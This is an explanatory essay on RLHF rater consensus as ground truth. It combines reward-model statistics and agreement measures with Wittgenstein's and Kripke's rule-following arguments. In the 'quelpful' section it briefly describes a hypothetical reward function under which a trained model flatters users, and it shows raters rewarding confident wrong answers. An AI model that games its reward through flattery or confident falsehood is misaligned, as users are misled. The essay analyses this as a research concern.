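# Whether agreement among human raters can serve as ground truth for AI training, and how checks against outcomes can catch errors the raters share

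## What do human raters supply when an AI model is trained on their judgments?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters, who are usually paid, read two or more answers to the same request and choose the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They use RLHF mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and mostly for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone.

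This kind of training needs a standard for judging answers right or wrong, which engineers call the ground truth. For a sum, the ground truth is the correct total. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so engineers use the rater consensus, the label that most or all raters give to an item. Whether consensus is an adequate substitute is partly a philosophical question about what makes a judgment correct and partly a statistical question about what happens when many people make the same mistake.

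RLHF is now only one part of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on verifiable rewards, which are scores computed by a test such as running a program. AI models now supply some of the comparisons used in RLHF, and the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is not public.

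### One comparison, from the rater's screen to the trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why bread rises. Answer A is fluent and confident, but it wrongly says that yeast fills the dough with oxygen. Answer B is shorter, hedges a little, and correctly names carbon dioxide. Four of five raters choose A. This result is plausible, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

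*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early account, and still the best documented, of how such choices shape a finished model. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each request, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model was trained on rankings for some 33,000 requests. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score better, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. No person labeled anything in that stage, so the raters' judgments affected it only through the reward model.

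The formula that carries it there comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a single score, r, and ties the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = s(r(A) − r(B)), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function s turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from which the modern method grew, compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For the bread question alone, four votes out of five for the answer about oxygen correspond to a lead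 of ln 4, or about 1.39 points.

### What the formula takes for granted about the raters

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind this formula: preferences are never circular, one number captures everything that makes an answer good, only the difference between two scores matters, and each choice is independent of the others and unaffected by who made it.

Real raters break these rules. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), their preferences can form a circle when different qualities dominate different comparisons. A rater might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity, and C to A for warmth, and no three scores can reproduce those choices. The same survey reports a proof that choices between pairs cannot reveal the mixture of tastes that produced them, and that raters have to rank three or more answers at once to reveal it. The usual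 training procedure does not try to recover this mixture, since it drops the rater's identity from the data. The reward model then fits an average rater, and *PEBS* (2026) points out that this average may match no actual person.

The formula treats choices as noisy signs of an underlying quality: the closer two answers are in quality, the more often raters will pick the worse one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people occasionally slip even on easy comparisons. This keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%, however far apart the scores are. But a random slip is as likely to favor one answer as the other, and neither version of the formula has a term for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. When four out of five raters are misled by the oxygen, the formula can only account for their preference by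 giving the answer they chose a higher score, just as it would if that answer were better.

### Pooling the labels and measuring agreement

Two common ways to turn five raters' choices into one label are a majority vote and an average. If four of the five prefer A, a majority vote records only "A is better", while an average records 0.8. The difference matters most when the vote is close. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show two real comparisons between summaries of online posts, each with 22 votes. One split 11 to 11, and the other went 22 to 0. If one voter in the tied comparison had switched, a majority vote would have recorded a winner for both pairs, while an average would have recorded 0.55 for one and 1 for the other. Neither method records who voted which way, and *Hidden Consensus* notes that majority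 votes can under-represent whole social groups.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that raters can disagree because a question is ambiguous or because they hold different values, not only because of measurement error.

In practice, most pairs don't get five votes. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, usually did the same, to collect as many labels as possible. The reward model then pools the judgments by fitting one set of scores to all the raters' choices across thousands of similar pairs. So the "consensus" behind a trained model is often a statistical estimate of how a vote would have gone.

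To find out how much raters agree, researchers give some items to several of them. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label. It was 72.6% among the InstructGPT contractors and 72% among those who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues. These figures sound higher than they are, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

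kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each rater picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and 72.6% becomes a kappa of about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction bites harder when one label is rare. Say two raters check 100 answers for harmful content and each flags ten:

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: safe |
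|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 2 | 8 |
| Rater 1: safe | 8 | 82 |

The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 answers. But two raters who each flagged ten answers at random would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. They hardly agree on the harmful answers, which are the ones that matter.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, show how much measured agreement can depend on the measure used. Two raters judged each of 720 pairs and could also answer "no preference". They gave the same label 59% of the time. Counting "no preference" as compatible with any answer raised the figure to 81%. A weighted kappa, which counts opposite choices as a greater disagreement than a choice paired with "no preference", was 0.40. When the researchers removed the pairs with the sharpest disagreements,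 kappa rose to 0.64, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. That description is fair if quality means consistency, but removing those pairs did not make the remaining labels more accurate, since it left them unchanged.

The data that raters agree on most is also not always the best to train on. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on a wide range of agreement levels predicted unseen choices best, ahead of the one trained only on near-unanimous pairs. The model trained only on low-agreement pairs did worst. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that models learn superficial lessons from easy pairs.

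### Two kilos heavy

Agreement statistics measure reliability, which is how far repeated or independent judgments match one another. Reliability differs from validity, which is how far judgments measure what they are meant to measure. For example, a man who weighs 70 kilos steps on five bathroom scales, all from a factory that set the zero point wrong, and reads 71.9, 72.1, 72.0, 71.8 and 72.2. The scales are very reliable, but they are all wrong. The small scatter is random error, which differs from scale to scale and cancels in the average. The shared error of two kilos does not cancel, so the average is exactly 72. Adding a hundred more scales from the same factory would make the average more precise but leave it about two kilos too high.

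When raters compare answers, being equally too generous to all of them does no harm, just as scales that add two kilos to everybody still show correctly which of two people is heavier. The same holds for the Bradley-Terry formula, since adding a constant to every score changes none of its predictions. Shared errors do harm when they raise the scores of some answers more than others, as when raters are swayed by confident prose. A later section covers the biases that researchers have found in raters.

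Raters can also consistently judge the wrong quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that raters' answers always express preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, they give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This rater will give the same answers a month later, so a consistency test will not detect the error.

In this light, the checks in the early studies seem narrower. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if some of the raters' errors were random and canceled out. Ouyang and colleagues brought in new contractors who had produced no training data and had not passed the screening test. These contractors agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the original raters did.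 This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that the new contractors would make too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters that trained it, because success shows that the model fits those raters' judgments, not that the judgments capture what matters.

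### Three things "consensus is ground truth" can mean

The strongest reading of the claim that rater agreement is ground truth is that agreement makes an answer correct, so no later discovery could show that the raters were wrong. A weaker reading treats agreement as evidence of correctness, and the quality of that evidence depends on how the raters came to agree. On this reading, an answer is right or wrong regardless of what the raters think, so a program that crashes or a plan that fails can count against their judgment. The most modest reading is practical. It treats agreement as the best label available, to be replaced only by a better label that someone is willing to pay for.

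Engineers rarely state which of these readings they mean. Stiennon and colleagues used the practical one, with their own opinion as the standard behind it. They defined their "ground-truth task" as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They relied on human judgment because automatic measures of summary quality tracked it poorly.

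*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Raters with this authority can settle what a system should do, as a legislature can, but their agreement doesn't settle what is true. Under this scheme, high agreement is a good sign when raters are all trying to identify the same thing, whether a fact or the designers' wishes, but it is the wrong test when they represent a public that disagrees. In that case, the percentage of raters who chose each answer is a better label than the majority vote.

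Under every reading, raters' judgments are limited because raters usually compare answers with each other and not with the truth. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. Even if every rater prefers A to B, both could be wrong.

How much that matters depends on the question, and three cases will serve to test the readings from here on.

Suppose a user asks an AI model for a program that counts the days between two dates. Five raters compare two candidate programs, and all of them prefer the tidier one, which miscounts whenever the period includes 29 February. Anyone can test the program on a few pairs of dates with known answers, and the raters' agreement has no effect on the result.

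Suppose a runner with a sore knee asks an AI model how to get back to running ten kilometers. Raters spend a few minutes choosing between an encouraging plan and a cautious one. It will take three or four months to see whether the knee holds up, and only for the plan the runner followed. By then, the raters' choice will long since have been used to train the reward model.

Someone asks an AI model for a joke about accountants to tell at a colleague's retirement party, and four of five raters find joke A funnier than joke B. There is no test of which joke is funnier, and no obvious later outcome to check the raters against. If people laugh at a joke, it is hard to see what more it would need to be funny. But the raters are reading the jokes on a screen, and the guests at the party may react differently.

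## Does agreement decide what counts as correct? Wittgenstein, Kripke and the majority argument

The idea that agreement makes an answer correct looks hopeless for the date-counting program, which gets leap years wrong whatever five raters think of it. There is a serious argument for the idea all the same. It grows out of a puzzle about rules in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which the American philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Set out in steps, the majority argument runs:

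1. No private fact about a person, such as a mental image, an intention or a habit, fixes how a rule applies to a case the person has never met.
2. Only the common practice of the people who use the rule fixes that.
3. The common practice in a new case is whatever most competent people say about it.
4. So what most competent people say about a new case is correct by definition.

Step 3 is easy to overlook, since it seems only to repeat step 2 in other words.

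Suppose a rater has learned from twenty worked examples to "prefer the more helpful answer" and now has to choose between the two plans for the runner with the sore knee. None of the examples was about injuries. The developers could add a second guideline, such as "count the user's long-term interests", but the rater would then have to decide how it applies to a runner who badly wants encouragement, and a third guideline would raise the same difficulty. The rater's feeling that the encouraging plan is helpful doesn't settle the question either, because that feeling may or may not fit the guideline. According to the majority argument, only the way raters in general apply the guideline can settle it. On this view, if four in five choose the encouraging plan, it is the more helpful one. If the runner's knee is worse three months later, that might show that the runner was unlucky or that helpful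 advice can end badly, but it could never show that the raters chose wrongly.

If that is right, a reward model has only one way of being wrong, which is to mispredict the vote.

### The pupil who went on "in the same way"

In section 185 of Wittgenstein's *Investigations*, a teacher has taught a pupil to write out number series on command and has tested the pupil on numbers up to 1000. When told to continue "add 2" past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil replies, "But I went on in the same way." Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because both ways of continuing fit all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". He compares this to someone who naturally reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back to the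 wrist.

One could reply that the right step is the one the teacher meant, and Wittgenstein allows that the teacher meant 1002 in the ordinary sense that, if asked, the teacher would have said 1002. But the teacher wasn't thinking of 1002 when giving the order, let alone of writing 100,036 after 100,034. Wittgenstein objects to the idea that the act of meaning had somehow already gone through the whole series before the pupil got there. He writes in section 198 that an interpretation "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". Further explanation therefore doesn't settle which step is right, since the pupil may take the explanation in an unexpected way too.

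Section 201 states the result as a paradox: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action fits the rule under some interpretation. Any action could then also conflict with the rule, so it would be pointless to speak of fitting or conflicting. Readers who stop there come away with a skeptical thesis, but Wittgenstein goes on to trace the paradox to a misunderstanding, the assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. He holds that people can also grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this shows in what they do when they obey or break it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the philosopher John McDowell thinks the right response is simply to correct the misunderstanding and not accept the paradox at all.

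On this account, what people do depends on training and custom. A traveler goes by a signpost only because signposts have a regular use. Wittgenstein therefore writes in section 202 that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule". If thinking so were enough, whatever the pupil felt sure of would be right, and the word "right" would mean nothing. So nobody can follow a rule "privately".

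Many readers have taken that as support for step 2 of the majority argument, but "privately" need not mean "without other people". The philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued in 1984 that a practice requires regular action on many occasions, not many agents, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* recounts. A castaway who notched a stick every morning would have a practice in this sense, and could discover on the tenth day that the ninth notch was missing. Interpreters still disagree about whether a person alone from birth could do this. For raters, that question matters less than what a practice settles once it exists.

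### Agreement in language and agreement in opinions

In section 241, the objector asks whether "human agreement decides what is true and what is false", which is almost exactly the conclusion of the majority argument. Wittgenstein rejects this, answering that the things people say are true or false, and that people agree in the language they use, which is "not agreement in opinions but in form of life". By a form of life he means, roughly, the shared activities, training and natural reactions in which words have their use.

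Two neighbors who argue over whether a parked car is blue or green under a yellow street lamp show the difference. They can disagree about the car only because they agree about the color of grass and of a clear sky, and agree that it makes sense to look again in daylight. If they called things "blue" with no pattern at all, any difference between their answers would be noise rather than disagreement.

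In section 242, Wittgenstein adds that communication requires agreement "in judgments" as well as in definitions, which brings him closer to the majority argument. His example is measurement. Describing a method of measuring is different from reporting a result, yet nobody would call an activity "measuring" if it gave wildly different results each time. But the need for some constancy applies to the activity as a whole, and it doesn't guarantee that each reading is correct. The five bathroom scales from the same factory give constant results, which is why they count as scales and also why it makes sense to find that they are two kilos out.

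Raters who compare answers agree in something like this background way. They all understand that a helpful answer has to do with what the user needs, and they would all reject a string of random letters. Without that shared understanding, they would have no question to vote on. When they vote four to one for the encouraging knee plan, the four agree in an opinion. Step 3 of the majority argument treats this agreement in opinion as if it were the background agreement.

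A remark in what the editors of the *Investigations* printed as Part II looks more favorable to the majority. Wittgenstein asks whether twice two would still be four if everybody believed it was five. He first grants that "Human beings believe that twice two is four" and "Twice two is four" mean different things. He then asks what it would be like for everybody to believe it was five, and can imagine only that people had a different calculus, or a technique that we would not call calculating. When he asks whether they would be wrong, he responds with another question, "Is a coronation wrong?" A coronation may look very odd to outsiders, but it can't be a mistaken answer because it doesn't answer a question.

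"Five" isn't a correct answer to anything either. If people universally and steadily said "five", they would be doing something other than our arithmetic, and the answer to our sum would stay the same. The raters who picked the tidy program use the same calendar as everybody else and overlooked 29 February. If someone pointed this out, they would take their choice back. They made a mistake within a shared practice, and nothing in the remark rules out everyone present, or even a whole community, making the same one.

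Wittgenstein adds that false moves in a game can only be exceptions, since if they became the norm, it would be a different game. A defender of the majority argument can reply that the argument only needs most moves to be right. But even if most moves in a practice are right, the move most people make on a particular occasion can be wrong. For example, nearly all the sums people do can be correct even if nearly everyone gets one particular sum wrong.

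Arithmetic is also a poor model for rating because raters often disagree. Wittgenstein observes in section 240 of the *Investigations* that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule, and he counts this calm as part of the framework in which language works. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. Rating is more like another case in the *Investigations*, judging whether someone's expression of feeling is genuine. People don't generally agree about this, yet Wittgenstein thinks that some judge it better than others, that they learn to do so from experience, and that those who know people better will generally make more accurate predictions. Much of their evidence is "imponderable", such as glance, gesture and tone. If someone claimed imponderable evidence about the structure of a chemical, he says, it would still have to be confirmed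 by consequences that can be weighed. In these remarks he appeals to experience and consequences, and never suggests deciding by majority.

### Sixty-eight plus fifty-seven

Kripke's book is more an argument than a commentary on Wittgenstein. He described the argument as one that struck him when he read Wittgenstein. It has become philosophers' standard version of the puzzle, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it in detail.

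Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, you work it out, and you answer 125. A skeptic says that you should have answered 5. The skeptic doesn't dispute the arithmetic, but suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5

Every sum you have done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If you meant quus in the past and want to keep using the word the same way, the answer is 5. Kripke agrees that it is absurd to suggest you meant quus. But if the suggestion is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the skeptic asks what that fact is. The skeptic grants you a perfect memory and complete knowledge of your own mind and behavior. The fact must pick out addition and exclude quus, and it must show why you ought to answer 125, not just that you do.

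Your past answers can't settle which function you meant, because they fit both. You might say you had an instruction in mind, which was to add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the lot. The skeptic replies that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which matches counting for small heaps but gives different results for larger ones. The skeptic can likewise reinterpret any further instruction you offer to explain the previous one.

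A more promising candidate is your disposition to give certain answers when asked. On this view, you mean addition because you would answer 125. Kripke has three objections. First, your dispositions are finite, since you will die before you can take in most numbers, so they also fit a function that differs from addition only for numbers too big for you. Second, you might be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and makes 19 + 19 come to 28. If Smith means whatever he is disposed to say, then he is correctly computing some other function rather than adding badly. Third, the skeptic asked what you should answer, and a disposition is only a fact about what you would answer.

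A defender of the theory might appeal to what you would say in ideal conditions, with a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke answers that nobody knows what you would say with a larger brain, since you might go insane. If ideal conditions are defined as those in which you carry out your intention to add, the theory assumes the intention it was meant to explain. Kripke also considers the idea that meaning addition is a basic mental state about which nothing more can be said, but he calls it desperate. Some philosophers find it much less desperate, including Paul Boghossian, who is sympathetic to it for the contents of thoughts.

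Having run out of candidates, the skeptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word.

### What the community does in Kripke's solution

Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable" and offers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a "skeptical solution". On this view, the fact the skeptic asks for doesn't exist, but ordinary talk about meaning never needed it. Philosophers had explained a sentence's meaning by its truth conditions, the circumstances that would make it true. Kripke replaces these with assertibility conditions, the circumstances in which speakers count as justified in saying it, and an account of why the practice of saying such things is useful.

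Miller (2020), in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, spells out the conditions for Jones, first as someone who has lived alone from birth and then as a member of a community:

| Statement | Jones alone: justified when | Jones in a community: justified when |
|---|---|---|
| "Jones means addition by 'plus'" | Jones is confident of how to go on | Jones tends to give the answers that the community gives when it is confident |
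| "125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57" | Jones is confidently inclined to answer 125 | the community is confidently inclined to answer 125 |
| "It seems to Jones that 125 is the correct answer" | Jones is confidently inclined to answer 125 | Jones is confidently inclined to answer 125 |

For the solitary Jones, being right and seeming right are the same. In the community they can differ, because Jones may be inclined to give one answer while everybody else gives another. The practice is also useful, because it helps to know whether a shopkeeper, or somebody who wants to borrow money, follows rules the same way you do. The community requires Jones to agree with the others often enough, especially on simple sums, and Jones's wrong answers have to look like slips in the usual procedure, which 5 for 68 + 57 does not.

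For Kripke, agreement entitles people to call an answer correct but doesn't make it correct, so its role is smaller than the majority argument requires. In a passage that Miller quotes, Kripke warns that his theory is not that the right value is by definition the one that "(nearly) all the linguistic community would give as the answer". That would be the dispositional theory again, with a community in place of the individual, and at least some of the same objections would apply. The obvious one to try is Smith's missing carry.

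The skeptic can ask the same question about the community. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the British philosopher Simon Blackburn with pointing out that a community's dispositions are finite too. Its members have added only so many numbers, and everything they will ever say fits both addition and some quus-like rival. Anyone who accepts step 1 of the majority argument on Kripke's grounds therefore can't consistently rely on step 2, because if nothing about one person fixes how the rule applies to a new case, adding more people doesn't fix it.

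Martin Kusch's defense of Kripke, *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006), divides the communal argument into three stages. The first is to reject the idea that something in the mind determines correct use in advance. The second is to replace truth conditions with assertibility conditions, and the third is to argue that our actual assertibility conditions leave no room for a purely private rule-follower. None of these stages makes the majority's verdict true by definition.

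A community's confidence about a sum has been tested. People redo the sum, work it out on paper, count their change and complain to the shopkeeper, and after all this they are still inclined to answer 125. Five raters who each looked at two programs for a few minutes have not tested their inclination in this way. A defender of the majority might argue that this difference doesn't matter, because Kripke's conditions let members of a community call an answer correct if the community is confident of it, but that ignores how the community became confident. A rater pool may also owe part of its agreement to the way a company chose it. Kripke's community decides whether to admit Jones by checking whether Jones answers as it does, and a company that screens applicants in the same way will end up with raters who agree.

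Kripke's solution is also disputed. On the usual reading, sentences about meaning have some function other than stating facts. Boghossian and others object that a sentence can have a function only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it, and the skeptic said no fact could establish that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a charge of incoherence. It also describes George Wilson's alternative reading, in which Kripke keeps facts about meaning but gives up one particular account of them. If the objection succeeds, the majority argument is no better off, because it relies on the same skeptical premise and doesn't include Kripke's solution.

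### A community with no standard to meet

The British philosopher Crispin Wright came closer to the majority argument two years before Kripke's book. In *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), Wright held that an individual can make sense of using language correctly only by reference to what the community would agree on. He added that the community itself has no further authority to refer to, and so no standard to meet.

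On Wright's view, an individual can be right or wrong by comparison with the community's agreed use, but the community as a whole has no standard to meet, so its agreed use is neither right nor wrong. Suppose the parties to a contract agree to abide by whatever an umpire decides. The umpire's decision agrees with itself, but that doesn't show whether it was a good decision. Wright's view therefore doesn't help an engineer who wants the rater consensus to be a true label and not merely a final one.

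Wright (1984) still stood by the main claim of the 1980 book but thought the book had relied too heavily on "antirealist" premises, which tie truth to what people can recognize. In essays collected in 2001, Wright holds that what a person intends depends on that person's own best judgment about it, and suggests that meaning works in much the same way. This gives the individual an authority that Wright had reserved for the community in 1980.

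Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, considers what guides us in the simplest cases. On one natural model of following a rule, I know what the rule requires in certain circumstances, and I see that those circumstances hold. In chess, for example, I know that a pawn must be exchanged for another piece when it reaches the far side of the board, and I see that mine has reached it. The model doesn't fit the word "red". The rule would be to call a thing "red" if it is red, but to apply it I must already be able to tell that the thing is red, which is most of what the rule was supposed to teach me. Wright concludes that in basic cases nothing really guides us, which is close to Wittgenstein's remark that when he obeys a rule he obeys it "blindly". This conclusion also removes a motive for the majority argument, because if nothing guides our simplest judgments, we don't need a majority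 to provide that guidance.

### Reward models and "quelpful" answers

Training a reward model poses a problem with the same structure as Kripke's. Raters make a finite number of choices, but the model has to score answers that no rater has seen. The rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model covered fewer than 300,000 answers, while the number a language model could write is practically unlimited.

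The Bradley-Terry formula makes the gap easy to see, since only the scores of answers in the recorded pairs enter into it. Take any reward function r that fits the raters' choices, and build another from it:

r*(x) = r(x), if answer x has fewer than 1,000 words; otherwise the number of compliments x pays the user

If the raters never saw an answer of 1,000 words, r and r* give the same probability to every choice the raters made, so no measure of fit to those choices can distinguish them. We could say that r rewards helpful answers and r* rewards "quelpful" ones. A language model trained for higher scores would behave the same under both until it wrote its first long answer, after which r* would reward it for flattery.

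Nobody expects a real reward model to learn r*, any more than they expect a child to learn quus. Neural networks tend to learn smoother functions rather than ones with an arbitrary break. The American philosopher David Lewis proposed a similar solution to Kripke's puzzle, that addition is a more natural function than quus and so a more eligible meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to this as an account of meaning, including that nobody finds out what they mean by comparing how natural different hypotheses are. Lewis's idea works better as an explanation of why reward models don't learn absurd rules.

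It gives no protection against rival rules that are also natural. Suppose that in every pair the raters saw, the more accurate answer was also the more confident one. "Reward accuracy" and "reward confidence" then fit the choices equally well, and neither has an arbitrary break. Confidence may even be simpler for a network to detect. The two rules favor different answers to the bread question. A label there might have ruled out "reward confidence", but most of the raters chose the confident answer about oxygen, so the labels now fit confidence better than accuracy. In Kripke's example, by contrast, the past sums are all correct.

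The parallel has limits. Kripke's skeptic grants you every fact about yourself and asks which of them makes it true that you meant addition, whereas an engineer has the more ordinary problem of too little evidence. There is also a fact about how a finished reward model scores a new answer, which anyone can check by running it. But running it doesn't show whether the score is the one it should have given. Wittgenstein makes the same point about machines in section 193. When we treat a machine as a symbol of how its parts must move, we forget that the parts may bend, break off or melt, and watching how they actually move doesn't tell us which movements were faults.

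Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the puzzle to language models, with the training data in place of your past sums. They argue that success on a fixed set of test questions, even unusual ones, never establishes that a model has acquired the rule behind them, because the test only adds a finite number of examples of the rule's use. In their addition experiments, models scored almost perfectly on sums of the length they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research delayed the collapse to longer sums, some considerably, but none prevented it. Barman and colleagues therefore want separate tests of whether a model can form a general rule and whether it can apply that rule. For one such test, they paired 214 school mathematics problems with variants that had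 the same structure but a different story and different numbers, and asked models to state the general function and then use it on the new values.

They say that the quus problem predicts the collapse. That seems to give the philosophy too much credit, because Kripke's argument would apply equally to a model that added million-digit numbers without error. Its answers would still fit some function that departs from addition for larger numbers. The experiments do show, more usefully, that good results inside the range of the training data can be a poor guide to results outside it. The researchers could establish this because addition has a procedure that gives the right answer to a sum of any length. Nobody has such a procedure for "prefer the more helpful answer", so a reward model could go wrong in the same way without anyone noticing.

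Barman and colleagues read Kripke as saying that a way of following a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. This is a stronger claim than Miller would allow Kripke, but it bases correctness on that practice rather than on a count of votes. They observe that a speaker answers to an ongoing practice, while a model under test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". A set of raters' choices is a similar record, which preserves what the raters said at the time but not what they would have said after somebody objected.

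This is a problem even for someone who accepts the majority argument and wants each new answer to have the score that most competent raters would support. Nobody has rated the new answer, so the standard has to be what raters would say about it, which depends on the circumstances. Most raters would prefer the tidier of the two date programs after looking at them for two minutes, but most of the same group would prefer the other if they had a calendar and could run both. The majority argument doesn't determine which of these majorities is correct by definition. We could specify the circumstances neutrally, such as "ten minutes and a calendar", but raters might still misapply the guideline in that time. Specifying "whatever circumstances lead raters to judge correctly" would presuppose a standard of correctness that their votes don't supply.

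## Can a whole community be wrong?

Wright (1980) held that a community has no standard to meet. If so, it can't be mistaken as a whole. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, tested this idea with the example of people who mistake a cow for a horse.

Neil knows what horses are and calls them "horse". On a dark enough night, he would also mistakenly call a cow "horse" if it looked enough like a horse. But under a theory where Neil's word "horse" means whatever he is inclined to call "horse", this would not be a mistake. His word would mean "horse or cow", so it would apply correctly to the cow.

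On the community view, which is meant to solve the problem, Neil is wrong whenever he departs from what other people would say. Boghossian asks what would prevent 17,000 people just like Neil from mistaking the same cow for a horse. Bad light and a horse-like outline affect everybody with normal human eyes in much the same way. Many mistakes are systematic like this, and magicians presumably rely on them. The whole community would call the cow a "horse" on a dark night, so on the community view "horse" still means "horse or cow". The same problem arises for other words, because almost everything has something that could be mistaken for it.

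Boghossian explains why a pure community view can't count only what the community says in daylight. Any theory that explains meaning by people's inclinations needs some feature that picks out the inclinations to use a word correctly, described without notions such as meaning or belief, which the theory is trying to explain. Nobody could find such a feature for Neil alone, so the community view proposed agreement with what the community is actually inclined to say. If someone now has to sort the community's inclinations into good and bad ones, they need the same kind of feature that nobody could find for Neil. Boghossian adds that if we are sorting inclinations anyway, we might as well sort Neil's and leave the community out.

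Other critics, including Simon Blackburn, had objected more simply that agreement and truth are different things. Boghossian agrees, but thinks a defender of the community view can reply that it replaces the ordinary notion of truth rather than analyzing it, and that this thinner notion is the best we can hope for after Wittgenstein's puzzle about rules. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that agreement could stand in for truth. When people agree without having colluded, their agreement usually gives others some reason to believe them, as truth would. But he objects that the replacement still gets the meanings of words wrong, since "horse" would still cover the cow. A defender could accept that as well, but "cow" and "dark" would then have equally strange meanings, and the defender would need those words to describe what happened in the field.

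The community view has a similar problem with the date-counting program. Suppose every rater reads the program and approves it as correct. Somebody then runs it to find the number of days from 27 February to 3 March 2024, and it returns 4. The right answer is 5, because 2024 was a leap year. Once the raters saw the two numbers, they would agree that they had made a mistake and take back their approval. Yet the pure community view implies that they made no mistake, because it defines a "correct" program as whatever they are all inclined to call correct. It also implies that if anyone is wrong, it is the person who ran the program.

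### What one person lacks, a group lacks too

Kripke's skeptic argued that nothing about a person alone determines which rule that person is following. In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) went through the skeptic's objections one by one and questioned whether appealing to a community helps answer any of them.

One complaint was that a person's inclinations are finite. Blackburn replies that a community's are finite too, and he doesn't find the complaint convincing even against an individual. A glass's brittleness covers what would happen if it struck a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if the glass would decay long before it got there. Neil is likewise inclined to carry digits and repeat steps, and these inclinations fix the answer he would accept to an enormous sum if he could repeat the steps often enough. He is also inclined to check his answers and withdraw some of them, so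 a slip need not become part of what he means.

A community can't tell what is right from what seems right to all its members, which is the same problem a person alone was said to have. Blackburn imagines a "thoroughly Goodmanned" community, named after Nelson Goodman, the American philosopher who invented deviant concepts similar to quus. Its members have each understood their lessons differently, and they agree only because the cases that would divide them haven't come up yet. They are convinced that they share a rule, and their record looks exactly like that of people who do. If such a community may simply regard its members as following one rule, Neil may regard himself and his earlier selves in the same way.

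A judgment can be right even if everyone else disagrees with it. If everyone else started saying that 57 + 68 = 5, a person who went on saying 125 would still be right. In some activities, though, what other people are doing is the standard. Blackburn's example is an orchestra with no score, in which any melody is as good as any other but the players have to harmonize. If most of them are playing notes from the chord of C major, someone who plays C sharp is wrong just because of what the others are playing.

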